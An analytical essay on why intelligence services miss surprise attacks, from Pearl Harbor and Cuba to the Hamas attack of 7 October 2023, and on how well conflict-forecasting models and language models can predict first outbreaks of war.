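A second reply is that anomaly detectors need no past examples of attack. One would probably have flagged the shipments to Cuba, but the analysts already knew about the build-up, which was why they wrote the estimate. In 1984, as with Ukraine in 2022, the dispute was about what unusual military activity meant. US analysts listed the odd Soviet indicators and then found ordinary reasons for nearly all of them. They attributed new high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a one-time exercise, but the posts stayed in operation long after it ended. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American nuclear attack, a fear the analysts had dismissed as propaganda.

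Related methods can flag situations that a model's training has not prepared it to handle. Developers may train several versions of a model and compare their answers, which tend to differ more where training data are sparse. Stadelmann and colleagues note that many existing systems lack such methods, which often need a lot of computing and specialist skill. The methods must also ignore trivial novelties. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the maximum range set in the program is 50.

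Language models offer a better answer to Brenner. Developers can train AI only on the past, as he says, but that does not mean a language model can predict only repeats of past events, because its training text also contains general knowledge about how governments weigh gains against risks. It could have constructed McCone's argument from the missile balance without an earlier case to copy.

Familiar text can still mislead such a model. Stadelmann and colleagues describe one that was asked about a surgeon and a boy, in a question that explicitly said the surgeon was the boy's father. It answered that the surgeon was his mother, the solution to a well-known riddle with similar wording. Language models have improved since, so this mistake is weak evidence about current ones. Brenner warns more broadly that even a humanlike AI would have biases, and that "a machine with a point of view can be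 surprised".

The analysts of 1962, however, had already thought of the missiles and given them too little weight, so a language model that only listed the possibility would have added nothing. The advisory board proposes that analysts give each scenario two weights, one for its probability and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Under that approach, an aid that put the chance of missiles in Cuba at 5 per cent could still have given officials a strong reason to photograph the west of the island. Officials finally approved the flight over San Cristóbal in October, after a CIA analysis had put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six.

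## The view that warnings fail with those who receive them, and the attack of 7 October 2023

Supporters and critics of decision aids disagree mainly about how well software would recognise a threat. A third group of writers thinks recognition is seldom the main problem. In their view, governments usually collect signals of a coming attack and someone reports them, but superiors or political leaders disbelieve the report or fail to act on it. If they are right, a better detector would change little, because its alerts would go to the same people.

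Pearl Harbor is a literal example. In an Army War College article on unambiguous warning, Regan Copple recounts that radar on Oahu picked up a group of approaching aircraft at 7:02 on the morning of the attack. The two operators telephoned the duty officer, who assumed the aircraft were American bombers arriving from the mainland and told them to disregard the contact. The radar had given the base almost an hour's notice, but nobody used that time.

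### Why Betts thought failure inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts gave this view its best-known form in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). He argued that in the famous cases, the leaders who received the analysis had most often made the decisive mistake. Analysts had sometimes made it, and the collectors of information seldom had. Leaders are busy and have policies to defend, and the evidence is nearly always ambiguous enough to fit what they already think.

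Betts also argued that the obvious remedies have drawbacks. If analysts always report the worst case, governments waste money on alerts, may provoke the adversary and, as Kent also warned, eventually stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues come to regard the objections as a formality. If several agencies submit rival assessments, a leader can pick the most convenient one. Software would have the same problems. An aid with a low threshold is much like an analyst who always reports the worst case, and a language model that argues the other side of every question could become as easy to ignore as an official devil's advocate.

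Betts thought reform would make failures somewhat rarer but would not end them. Wagner (2024), in *Israel’s Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, summarises the practical lesson as the need to prepare for the occasions when warning fails. That is sensible advice, but it leaves room for decision aids. Even if some failures are inevitable, an aid that prevented one in five failures would be very valuable.

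### Waiting for certainty

Copple adds that leaders may fail to act on a warning because military plans often depend on "unambiguous warning", meaning notice that leaves no doubt that war is about to begin. Copple once watched US officers argue for more than 90 minutes over what would count as such a warning, and they ended further apart than they started. An attacker has good reason to keep the evidence ambiguous, so a government that waits for certainty may still be waiting when the attack begins.

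In 1973 Israel counted on 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack, enough time to call up its reserves. Its intelligence officers had an informal checklist of what they believed Egypt needed before it would go to war: aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. They therefore watched Egyptian airfields while Egypt prepared to send ground forces across the Suez Canal. Israel ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day of the attack.

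Copple recommends that military planners stop relying on unambiguous warning and base their plans on an adversary's posture and readiness for war. This suggests that decision aids could be useful even if the third view is correct. A forecast of a 10 per cent chance of attack will not satisfy an officer who wants certainty, but it could trigger a small precaution if commanders had agreed beforehand that 10 per cent was enough.

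Copple also describes a chain of four steps, taken from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, at which warning can fail. An intelligence service may not collect evidence of what the enemy is doing. Its analysts may misinterpret the evidence. Decision-makers may not act on the interpretation, or may respond wrongly. Writers on the Hamas attack of 2023 have found fault at all four steps.

### The attack and the public record

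On the morning of Saturday 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets from Gaza into Israel and sent several thousand fighters across the border in more than 100 places. They overran more than 20 villages and several army bases, including the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which was responsible for defending that border. They killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

The attack is the best-documented recent case of surprise against a state that already relied heavily on technology to watch its adversary, but the record is incomplete. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary, as Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* Most of the evidence comes from the army's investigations of itself, leaks, and details released by the military censor. Wagner suspects that the early leaks were selected to keep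 attention on the army's failure.

### Jericho Wall

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, obtained a Hamas attack plan in April 2022, according to *Bringing Politics Back In*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. Israeli officers code-named it Jericho Wall. The plan described a rocket barrage, drones that would knock out cameras and remote-controlled machine guns, and fighters on motorcycles and paragliders who would capture military posts and villages and take hostages. It gave no date, but the officers understood that Hamas would choose a Sabbath or a Jewish holiday, when fewer soldiers would be guarding the border.

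Senior officers knew about the plan. The commanders of military intelligence and of Southern Command were briefed on it in May 2022, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study by Hanauer and Connell (2024) for the US Institute for Defense Analyses. In July the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told senior commanders that an invasion of this kind was the most serious threat their forces faced in defending Israel. The commanders thought Hamas incapable of it and took no action. It is less clear how much further up the plan was reported. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, no report of it reached the most senior military leaders, the defence minister or the prime minister.

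The commanders' judgement was part of a broader conception that Hamas was deterred from attacking and in any case too weak for a large attack. There was evidence for it. Hamas had stayed out of two short rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023. It benefited from Qatari money that Israel allowed into Gaza, and thousands of Gazans had jobs in Israel. In May 2023 the head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, said publicly that Hamas had come out of its 2021 war with Israel believing that another round would not serve its purposes. Like the CIA's estimate on Cuba, the conception was inferred from the adversary's recent behaviour, but the Israelis also had Hamas's written plan to attack.

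### Warnings from the border and from Unit 8200

The women soldiers who monitored the border from military posts reported from early 2023 at the latest that Hamas was practising with drones and paragliders and rehearsing attacks on tanks. In the last few months they saw drones every day, some within 300 metres of the fence. About six weeks before the attack, they noticed that Hamas had built an exact replica of an Israeli armed observation post and was using drones to practise hitting it. One lookout said afterwards that Hamas "didn't try to hide anything". Intelligence officers explained the activity as training or, at worst, preparation for a small raid to take hostages.

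A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom most accounts call V, compared these exercises with Jericho Wall and concluded that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. She wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that the plan no longer existed only on paper, and that the army would probably not get enough notice to prevent the attack, so it should work out now how to limit the damage. (*Bringing Politics Back In* attributes this email to a lookout, but Hanauer and Connell attribute it to V.) Her advice was close to what Copple recommended a year later.

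The division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, told her that it was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* (2026), which calls her W. When she contacted the division again in late September, he decided to discuss the matter after the festival of Sukkot, which was ending when Hamas attacked.

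Accounts of another warning differ. Hanauer and Connell write that a source in Gaza, whom Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, considered credible, told the service that an attack would come in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell on 24 and 25 September. Wagner cites a television report that a source had supplied the actual date two months ahead, but that Shin Bet had not yet established whether the source was reliable. If the first version is right, the predicted date was about a week too early, and a quiet week after Yom Kippur would have made the warning look like a false alarm.

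The army acted on some warnings. On 19 September intelligence staff in the Gaza Division distributed a report on Hamas units that were practising raids and learning how to hold captives. Some officers in Southern Command thought a limited attack around Yom Kippur so likely that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused, but Southern Command raised its readiness and the army sent more infantry to the border. Commanders were willing to prepare for a small raid, which fit their beliefs about Hamas, but they considered a major ground attack impossible.

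### The last night

Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) report in *October 7* that at least five signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command during the night of 6 October. Dozens of SIM cards became active in Gaza, rocket units moved in unusual ways, and Hamas redeployed its anti-tank forces. There was also suspicious activity among senior Hamas figures and near a bunker belonging to Mohammed Deif, the group's military commander. Baruch (2026), in the Hebrew article *Two More Signs Before the 7 October Massacre*, reports that there were 45 SIM cards and that they were Israeli, which could have suggested that their users expected to be in Israel soon.

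The censor released the details about the anti-tank forces and the bunker only on 4 November 2026. Eyal and Ben Kimon write that Israeli intelligence detected Deif entering an underground shelter. Their Hebrew version, *Now It Can Be Published* (2026), more cautiously describes an indication that Hamas was putting Deif's emergency tunnel into use, without a definite identification of Deif himself. This is a weaker warning sign, because Hamas might also ready a shelter for an exercise or out of fear of an Israeli strike.

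Officers assessed the signs one at a time and found a reassuring explanation for each. According to The Yeshiva World's *Missed in the Dark* (2026), which relays another outlet's report, officers took the signs for routine activity or a Hamas exercise. But Wagner describes a meeting that night at which the army and Shin Bet discussed a possible infiltration and decided to send a few specialist counter-terrorism units to the area. Nobody called up reserves, recalled soldiers on leave or alerted the border posts.

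### The machines involved

The machines in the public record of the 7 October attack did several different jobs, hardly any of which involved prediction. Even so, people now often say that AI failed to predict the attack, which early commentators called a "high-tech failure".

The border had sensors, cameras, surveillance drones and remote-controlled machine guns. *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023) describes how Hamas disabled them. Snipers fired at the cameras, small drones dropped explosives on gun turrets and on the generators of communications towers, and jamming stopped the regional headquarters from sending an alert. Paragliders flew too low and slowly for air-defence sensors to detect them easily. Hamas also fired several thousand rockets in a fraction of an hour, more than the Iron Dome interceptors could handle. The previous maximum was 470 in a day.

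Carchidi concludes that this was not a case of distribution shift, because Hamas destroyed, overloaded or avoided the equipment rather than fooling it. He blames the commanders for leaving the border without a human reserve. His analysis concerns the morning of the attack, and he wrote it when little about the earlier warnings was public. In the months before the attack, the surveillance had worked well enough for the lookouts to see the rehearsals.

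The second technology was speech-to-text software. In July 2026 Roni Numa, the reserve general in charge of the army's inquiry into Jericho Wall, spoke publicly about his findings for the first time. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him as "very shocked" that serious people in the intelligence units had thought such software could replace their signallers. Numa wanted an Arabist who understood the language and culture to interpret what they heard, rather than a machine that only transcribed it.

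This is the closest thing to a fault in machine learning in the public evidence, since modern speech-to-text programs are usually trained models. A transcript can lose a speaker's tone, a regional expression, or the hint that an ordinary phrase is a code. But Numa did not cite a conversation that the software had got wrong or say how many specialists it had replaced. His inquiry was still under way, and he chiefly criticised the people who had decided that transcription was enough.

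The third was Unit 8200's data system. Wagner relies here on the journalist Ben Caspit, who reviewed the unit's classified study of its own failure. Staff had once "pushed" assessments to senior officers. After new technology put the intelligence into a common pool, analysts had to "pull" out what they needed by thinking of the right query. One junior analyst did not know the directorate's term for traffic analysis data, which shows who is communicating but not what they say, so he missed key signals of unusual activity before the attack. The signals were in the system and had not been dismissed, but finding them depended on an inexperienced analyst's query.

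There appears to be no public account of a trained model that received evidence of the attack and rated it as harmless. In the documented cases, people dismissed the evidence. Much of the material is still secret, so such a case may yet emerge, but present evidence does not show that a forecasting model or anomaly detector failed, or that one would have worked.

### Four explanations

People who have written about the attack disagree about how much weight to give the belief about Hamas, trust in technology, the organisation of Israeli intelligence, and politics.

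| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about Hamas | Officers called the plan imaginary and found an innocent reason for every sign | Some people with the same evidence reached the right conclusion |
| Trust in technology | The army kept few troops behind the border barrier, and some officers thought transcription could replace Arabic specialists | The West Bank also drew troops away |
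| Organisation | Analysts had to search for data that others had once sent out, and senior officers discounted junior women | Generals had received a briefing on the plan |
| Politics | The government gave priority to the West Bank and discounted warnings that Israel looked weak | Intelligence chiefs were themselves saying that Hamas was deterred |

The explanations overlap. On the day of the attack, Israel had 35 battalions in the West Bank and only three on the Gaza border, according to Hanauer and Connell. The belief that Hamas was deterred, along with the barrier and its sensors, made this seem safe. This deployment also suited a government whose coalition partners cared most about West Bank settlements. Carchidi cannot tell whether the army trusted the technology because it needed the troops elsewhere, or moved the troops because it trusted the technology.

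Hanauer and Connell come closest to the pure form of the third view. They argue that analysts connected the evidence but Israel's political and military leaders were unwilling to see the connections. This fits V's experience well, and she described the pattern in writing before the attack, so it is not a product of hindsight. Her case still reflects some selection bias, because journalists look for the analyst who was right and not for colleagues whose warnings proved wrong.

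But the people who rejected her warning were mostly intelligence officers. In Milshtein (2026), *50 years and one day*, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph contrasts this with 1973, when many people in military intelligence warned of danger and its chief ignored them. In 2023, he says, most of the directorate was wrong. The case therefore does not fit well with the view that analysts know and leaders will not listen. Generals and ministers cannot refuse to act on a warning if a lieutenant colonel stops it before it reaches them.

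*Bringing Politics Back In* puts more responsibility on the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In the summer of 2023 the heads of two intelligence agencies warned that Israel's enemies saw its internal divisions as weakness and might go to war. Netanyahu discounted the warnings because the divisions came from his own government's programme. He also had no political reason to question the comforting estimate of Hamas. The article concludes that there are no technical or organisational fixes for the political roots of surprise. That seems right when a leader has heard a warning and finds it inconvenient. It is less convincing about Jericho Wall, which by the article's own account never reached Netanyahu. Egypt's intelligence chief says he warned Netanyahu personally ten days before the attack, but Netanyahu's office denies it.

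Wagner proposes that a case is probably an intelligence failure if different intelligence staff or procedures might have produced a different result, but probably not if that would have taken different leaders or policies. A decision aid changes procedures, so it could have helped only to the extent that 7 October was an intelligence failure. The pooled data system and the treatment of V suggest that it partly was.

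### Where an aid could have changed the outcome

Collection was not the main weakness, although Israel had few human sources in Gaza and had closed the army's open-source intelligence unit. In September 2023 Gazan media reported joint exercises in which armed groups practised kidnapping soldiers and storming settlements. A language-model assistant could have found and translated that coverage with little effort, but the division was already describing this kind of training in its own reports.

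An aid could have helped more with interpretation. Software could have compared every lookout's report with the steps in Jericho Wall, kept a list of the steps Hamas had rehearsed, and sent it to everyone concerned. V did the comparison herself, but what happened to her conclusion depended heavily on one officer's reaction. An automatic alert to several headquarters would have been harder for one person to stop, and the junior analyst would not have needed to know what to search for.

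An aid could have combined the five signs on the last night before the attack. Suppose each sign appears on one quiet night in ten, so that none is alarming alone. If they were independent, all five would coincide on one night in 100,000, so it would be reasonable to look for a common cause, which could be an exercise as well as an attack. Suppose that over ten years exercises produce all five signs on 50 nights, and an attack produces them on one. The chance that such a night precedes an attack is then 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

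Jericho Wall could have improved that estimate, because officers expected the attack on a Sabbath or a holiday. If the 50 exercises were spread evenly over the week, about seven would fall on the eve of a Sabbath, and the chance of an attack after such a night would be roughly 1 in 8. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what an aid might have contributed. It could have recognised that the activity was coordinated rather than coincidental and that the night was more dangerous than usual, but not whether Hamas was preparing an exercise or an invasion.

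Events that night also support the critics of decision aids. A forecasting model trained on Hamas's behaviour since 2021 would have had the same weakness as the imagined model of Soviet aid in 1962, because its data would have contained no mass invasions. Officers who called the plan imaginary could have cited the model's low estimate of the risk to V. A language-model assistant that worked mainly from official assessments might have repeated their claim that Hamas was deterred.

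Even a good estimate of 1 in 8 would have reached people who were waiting for something more definite. A later section describes experiments on whether an officer who rejects a colleague's warning would accept the same warning from software. Commanders could have relied less on that officer's judgement by deciding in advance what to do at a given level of risk. For example, they could have agreed to wake every border post whenever several steps of Jericho Wall appeared on the eve of a holiday. On the invented figures, this would have disturbed the soldiers' sleep on about seven nights in ten years. Such a rule would not have required machine learning, although software could have helped to apply it consistently.

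It is still unclear whether the army could have made good use of the notice. A ten-month army inquiry found that the soldiers at the Paga post, where 18 died, had not trained for a large assault and lacked suitable equipment and prepared defences, as Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Paga troops never drilled for large-scale assault before 18 were killed*. In Cohen (2026), *The Problem Was Not in the Intelligence*, the retired general Gershon Hacohen says that only two posts around Gaza were ready for battle, and that warnings do nothing when the conception is wrong. He believes that even waking the prime minister that night would not have changed the situation.

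Hacohen is probably right that a few hours' warning could not have produced a prepared defence. It would still have been enough to wake the garrisons, put soldiers in their positions and start recalling troops from leave, none of which requires new training. Hanauer and Connell think Israel could probably have prevented or greatly contained the attack if officials had properly analysed, shared and acted on the information they already had. But the warnings they consider went back more than a year, which would have left time to train the soldiers and move battalions back to Gaza. An aid that persuaded someone in 2022 could have made far more difference than one that raised the alarm the night before the attack.

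## Whether trained models foresee a first outbreak

If an adversary attacks once in 1,000 weeks, a program that always predicts "no attack" is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model warns of attacks. A better test is how it scores the few cases in which violence began where there had been none. Researchers who forecast armed conflict have run such tests for several years, but mostly on public data about civil wars, so their results are only indirect evidence about surprise attacks by states.

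### The VIEWS competitions

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a forecasting project based at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. The British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts, according to *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report from PRIO to a funder. The project seldom learns what the governments use them for.

VIEWS also runs competitions in which research teams forecast the same events from the same data. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest, for which 13 teams submitted 24 models. The teams forecast how many people would die each month in conflicts involving a government, and could do so for every country in the world, for squares of territory in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. Each square is half a degree across, or about 55 kilometres near the equator.

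Most of the correct answers are zero, because no one died in such a conflict in 87 per cent of country-months or 99 per cent of square-months.

In the previous competition, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. Hegre and colleagues report that, on common measures, most of the models had larger errors than a rule that always forecast no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. For example, most of the country-level models did not predict the spread of Islamist violence from Mozambique into Tanzania in October 2020.

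The models lost to "no change" partly because of how the organisers scored them. The competition's independent judges thought one of the measures favoured "no change" too heavily, so they ranked the entries by squared error instead and found that some models beat it. But nobody disputes the miss in Tanzania, which matters more to a warning staff than the ranking does.

### Why the tail of a forecast matters

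In the earlier competition, each team gave a single number for each place and month. The organisers came to think that this format hid what users most need to know. Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts that both have a mean of 1.2 deaths. The first gives a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120. The second gives a 40 per cent chance of no deaths and a 60 per cent chance of two. (The article prints "one fatality" in the second forecast, but that would make the mean 0.6.) An official could reasonably ignore the second forecast, but the first includes a small chance of a massacre.

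For the 2023/24 competition, the organisers therefore asked for a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible death toll. The unlikely but very high tolls form its tail. A surprise attack would usually fall in the tail, because the most likely outcome in any month is that nothing happens.

The organisers' main measure, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual death toll. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. If a model gives zero deaths a probability of 100%, its score equals the actual toll.

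This measure gives a lot of credit for identifying dangerous months but little for acknowledging a small risk. Suppose that 120 people die in one month out of 100 and nobody dies in the other 99. A model that always gives a zero chance of deaths has an average score of 1.20. A model that gives a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths every month, which matches the base rate, does only slightly better, at 1.19. A third model that gives a 50 per cent chance of 120 deaths in both the fatal month and one quiet month, and a zero chance in the rest, scores 0.60.

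The organisers also scored some simple forecasts as benchmarks for the teams. One, called Conflictology, treats each of a country's last 12 monthly death tolls as equally likely to recur. The table gives the average country-level scores.

| Simple forecast | 2018–2023 | 2022 only |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 |
| The last known monthly toll continues | 158.2 | 131.0 |
| Conflictology | 49.4 | 124.0 |

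Recent history was a useful guide over the six years as a whole, but in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, Conflictology did slightly worse than a forecast of worldwide peace. The averages depend heavily on a few sudden, very large wars, which the simple forecasts could not foresee. Hegre and colleagues note that nine of the ten highest single scores came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, and that six of those nine were in 2022.

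### The forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025

In June 2024 the teams also had to submit forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. This is a stricter test than the forecasts for 2018 to 2023, because nobody could have adjusted a model to fit events that had not yet happened.

PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the competition in February 2025, both for countries and for the small squares. Two statistical models were close behind at the country level. These standings covered only part of the forecast year, so the final order may have been different. The competition ended later in 2025, and the organisers publish the monthly and overall scores on a public leaderboard.

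Conflictology was ahead of the trained models at that stage, even though at the country level it cannot predict a first outbreak. If a country has had no deaths for 12 months, all 12 of its possible tolls are zero, and Conflictology assigns war a probability of zero. A government that had chosen the system at the top of the February leaderboard would therefore have had no warning of a new war. Some of the entries had a similar limitation. In a preprint issued as the forecast year began, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) describe one model, fitted to each country's past tolls, as unable "by construction" to predict the outbreak of conflicts.

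Conflictology could lead because much of the killing that year took place in well-known wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a newer model on almost the same period, counts 77 countries with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. The toll was 57,166 in Ukraine and 17,427 in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Both wars had begun long before the teams submitted their forecasts. A model could score well by estimating how deadly they would remain, which is useful for planning relief but has little to do with predicting surprise.

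The leading trained models for the small squares came from a group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The models work in two steps (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*). The first step estimates whether anyone will die in a square, and the second uses only past cases with deaths to estimate how many people will die. The group tuned the models on nearly 4.4 million monthly records, of which fewer than 1 in 250 included a death.

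On the test years 2018 to 2023, these models beat a set of simple forecasts based on past violence, with very few exceptions, though the differences were small in absolute terms. When the group compared average ranks across all countries, the simple forecasts had an advantage in countries without violence, where any predicted risk counts as an error. When the group looked only at countries and years with some violence, its own models were clearly better. But a user cannot know in advance which countries will have violence, and these cases combine new outbreaks with wars that had been going on for years.

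Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will begin, and they attribute this largely to the data. Poverty, terrain and political institutions affect the risk of war but change too slowly to show in which month it will start. Often the only detailed records that change from month to month are those of past violence, so the models rely on them heavily.

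A forecast can then become little more than a smoothed copy of the recent past. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast closely resembled the map of the previous year's deaths, spread a little into the surrounding squares. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. A rival model predicted eight such squares, but its developers chose the example, so it may not be typical. It still shows how a model can correctly identify a dangerous region yet add little to what an analyst would learn from the previous year's map.

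### News text and countries long at peace

Past violence is a strong predictor of outbreaks because wars tend to recur. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) counted 2,112 outbreaks, defining an outbreak as a month with at least one conflict death after a month with none. Right after fighting stopped in a country, the risk of another outbreak was close to 40 per cent. Almost 90 per cent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous violence. In countries with more than ten years of peace, the monthly risk was about 0.2 per cent.

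Researchers called predicting outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem", and tested whether news reports could help. They collected more than four million articles from three newspapers and two news services. A program sorted the vocabulary into 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and religion, without being told which ones mattered for war. It then calculated each topic's share of the month's news about each country. A second program, a random forest, combined these shares with the time since the last violence. It averages the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

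For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, the researchers trained the model only on earlier news and conflicts, then forecast the next month. They scored the forecasts by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month just before an outbreak than to one followed by peace. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

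| Information used | All outbreaks | After ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Past violence was an excellent predictor overall, but it was no better than chance in countries that had been at peace for ten years. In those countries, news provided all the model's ability to tell dangerous months from safe ones. A developer who saw only the first column would have wrongly concluded that news added nothing. The figure of 0.79 is imprecise because there were few outbreaks in these countries, but even the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval (0.72 to 0.86) is clearly better than chance. In forecasts for a year ahead, the combined model still scored 0.73 on these countries.

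Some of the useful topics had no direct connection with violence. Before outbreaks in long-peaceful countries, the share of terrorism in the news nearly doubled, while news about the economy, trade and international relations became relatively scarce. An analyst with a list of military indicators might not have thought to count articles about trade, which supports the claim of Balakrishnan and colleagues that a model can find indicators nobody has listed. Mueller and Rauh also tried adding commodity prices and standard measures such as child mortality, and found no consistent improvement.

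The researchers chose an alarm threshold by assuming that an outbreak costs $100 billion, that a month of preventive action costs $1 billion, and that such action works one time in four. Under these assumptions, it was best to act whenever the risk exceeded 4.7 per cent. The model gave no warning of the violence in Belarus in August 2020. It raised a long alarm over Lesotho in 2014, when a political crisis led to gunfire and reports of an attempted coup, but the conflict records contain no outbreak there. It correctly flagged Tunisia and Cameroon, but long before violence began. About 16 per cent of all alarms, including those for countries with recent wars, preceded an outbreak.

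A model can have a good AUC even when the risks it estimates are very low. If the estimated monthly risk in a long-peaceful country is 0.2 per cent and the news raises that estimate fivefold, it is still only 1 per cent. The model has directed attention to the right place, but few governments would mobilise an army over a 1 per cent risk.

Samuel Bazzi and colleagues were more pessimistic in a study of Colombia and Indonesia, which circulated in 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2022. Although they had unusually detailed local data on both countries, the models "poorly predict new outbreaks or escalations of violence", as Mueller and Rauh quote them. Mittermaier and colleagues cite the study to support their view that models find dangerous places more easily than dangerous times.

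The two findings are compatible. Bazzi and colleagues forecast violence in particular localities within two countries that had long experienced it, whereas Mueller and Rauh ranked whole countries by risk. National news may indicate that a country is becoming unstable without indicating which district will be affected. The studies also used different standards, and a model that ranks months better than chance may still be too weak to act on.

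Both studies are now several years old. A later system from the Conflict Forecast project, which publishes the forecasts that grew out of Mueller and Rauh's work, entered the 2023/24 VIEWS competition using 15 news topics and past violence. PRIO did not name it among the leaders in February 2025. The competition scored all countries together, whereas the advantage of news text had appeared only when the researchers separated out the long-peaceful ones, so the outcome does not refute the earlier result. A competition that scored first outbreaks separately would be a fairer test. Canada's defence department and armed forces have been running another contest, due to end in 2026, in which ten teams forecast conflict deaths and supply machine-generated explanations of the results.

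### Language models

Mueller and Rauh's program only measured how often groups of words appeared. It could detect that a country's newspapers were writing more about the army, but not whether a minister had threatened a neighbour or promised to withdraw. A language model can make that distinction, so if word counts alone contained useful information about first outbreaks, a language model should be able to extract more from the articles.

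Pruet and colleagues reported expert-level forecasting, so any judgement based on the models of 2023 or 2024 is out of date. To be useful for warning, the improvement must extend to the rare occasions when a long peace ends.

Even measuring progress is difficult, because newer models are trained on more recent text. Earlier tests used fixed sets of questions with known answers, and one covered questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024. The newest models were soon trained on text from after that period, which might have contained the answers. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes this problem and introduces ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions and includes forecasts from people for comparison.

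A forecaster can have a good average score over many questions and still give poor warning. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether one state will attack another by a certain date, and two attacks occur. The first forecaster puts the chance at 2 per cent every time. The second puts it at 60 per cent for eight questions, including the two where attacks occur, and at 1 per cent for the others. The table gives their average squared errors, where lower is better.

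| Forecaster | All 100 questions | The two attacks | The 98 other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent every time | 0.020 | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| 60 per cent for eight, 1 per cent for the rest | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

The first forecaster has the better overall score but gave no warning of either attack. The second warned of both but also raised six false alarms, and scored worse because 60 per cent was too high for a group in which only a quarter of the cases ended in attack. If the second forecaster had given those cases 25 per cent, its overall score would have been 0.015, better than the first's. Results for language models on geopolitical questions are therefore much more informative if testers report separate scores for cases where the existing situation continued and cases where it changed. Both scores are necessary, since a forecaster who always predicted war would look perfect on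 the attacks alone.

Forecasting tests also help the model a lot, because someone has already thought of the event and written a question about it. The chatbots that guessed the date of the strikes on Iran in 2026 were asked when the strikes would come. Before a surprise attack, perhaps nobody thinks to ask about it. Officers in the Gaza Division had the plan for a mass invasion but called it imaginary, so they had no reason to request a forecast of it.

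Software could reduce this problem because asking a language model a question takes almost no effort. An agency could ask the model every week, whether or not any analyst was worried, how likely each adversary was to attack by each of several methods, and look for probabilities that had risen. A long enough record of these forecasts would also give the agency evidence of the model's accuracy before having to rely on it. Routine questioning would not help with a method of attack that neither the analysts nor the model had imagined.

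### From civil violence to a concealed attack

A first outbreak in these studies differs from a strategic surprise. Mueller and Rauh counted any month with even one conflict death, so many of their outbreaks were small terrorist attacks or clashes. A model that foresees these may be detecting public disorder, which journalists report because it is visible. A state preparing a surprise attack can forbid its newspapers to mention the preparations, but the quarrel behind them is usually harder to hide. News text might therefore reveal that relations were deteriorating, as they were between Japan and the United States in 1941. American officials already knew that, but they did not know where Japan would attack.

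Many strategic surprises happen between adversaries who have fought recently. Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and Israel had fought armed groups in Gaza only five months before October 2023. By Mueller and Rauh's definition, neither place was a hard case. A model based on past violence would have correctly predicted further deaths in both, but the prediction would have been useless because the surprise was the scale of the attack. Warning of such an attack depends on the tail of the forecast. PRIO gives the example of a forecast that about ten people will die next month, with a small chance that the number will be as high as 1,000. For Gaza or Ukraine, a warning staff would have needed to see the second figure rise.

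The competition results give little reason to think that trained models can foresee a first outbreak. Simple forecasts based on recent violence lost their advantage in 2022, but trained models have improved on such forecasts only modestly. However, the researchers had older and more limited data than intelligence agencies have. Their forecasts for July 2024 used data that ended in April, and the data supplied to the teams included no intercepted messages or reports from spies. An agency with daily satellite images might do much better at estimating when an attack will come.

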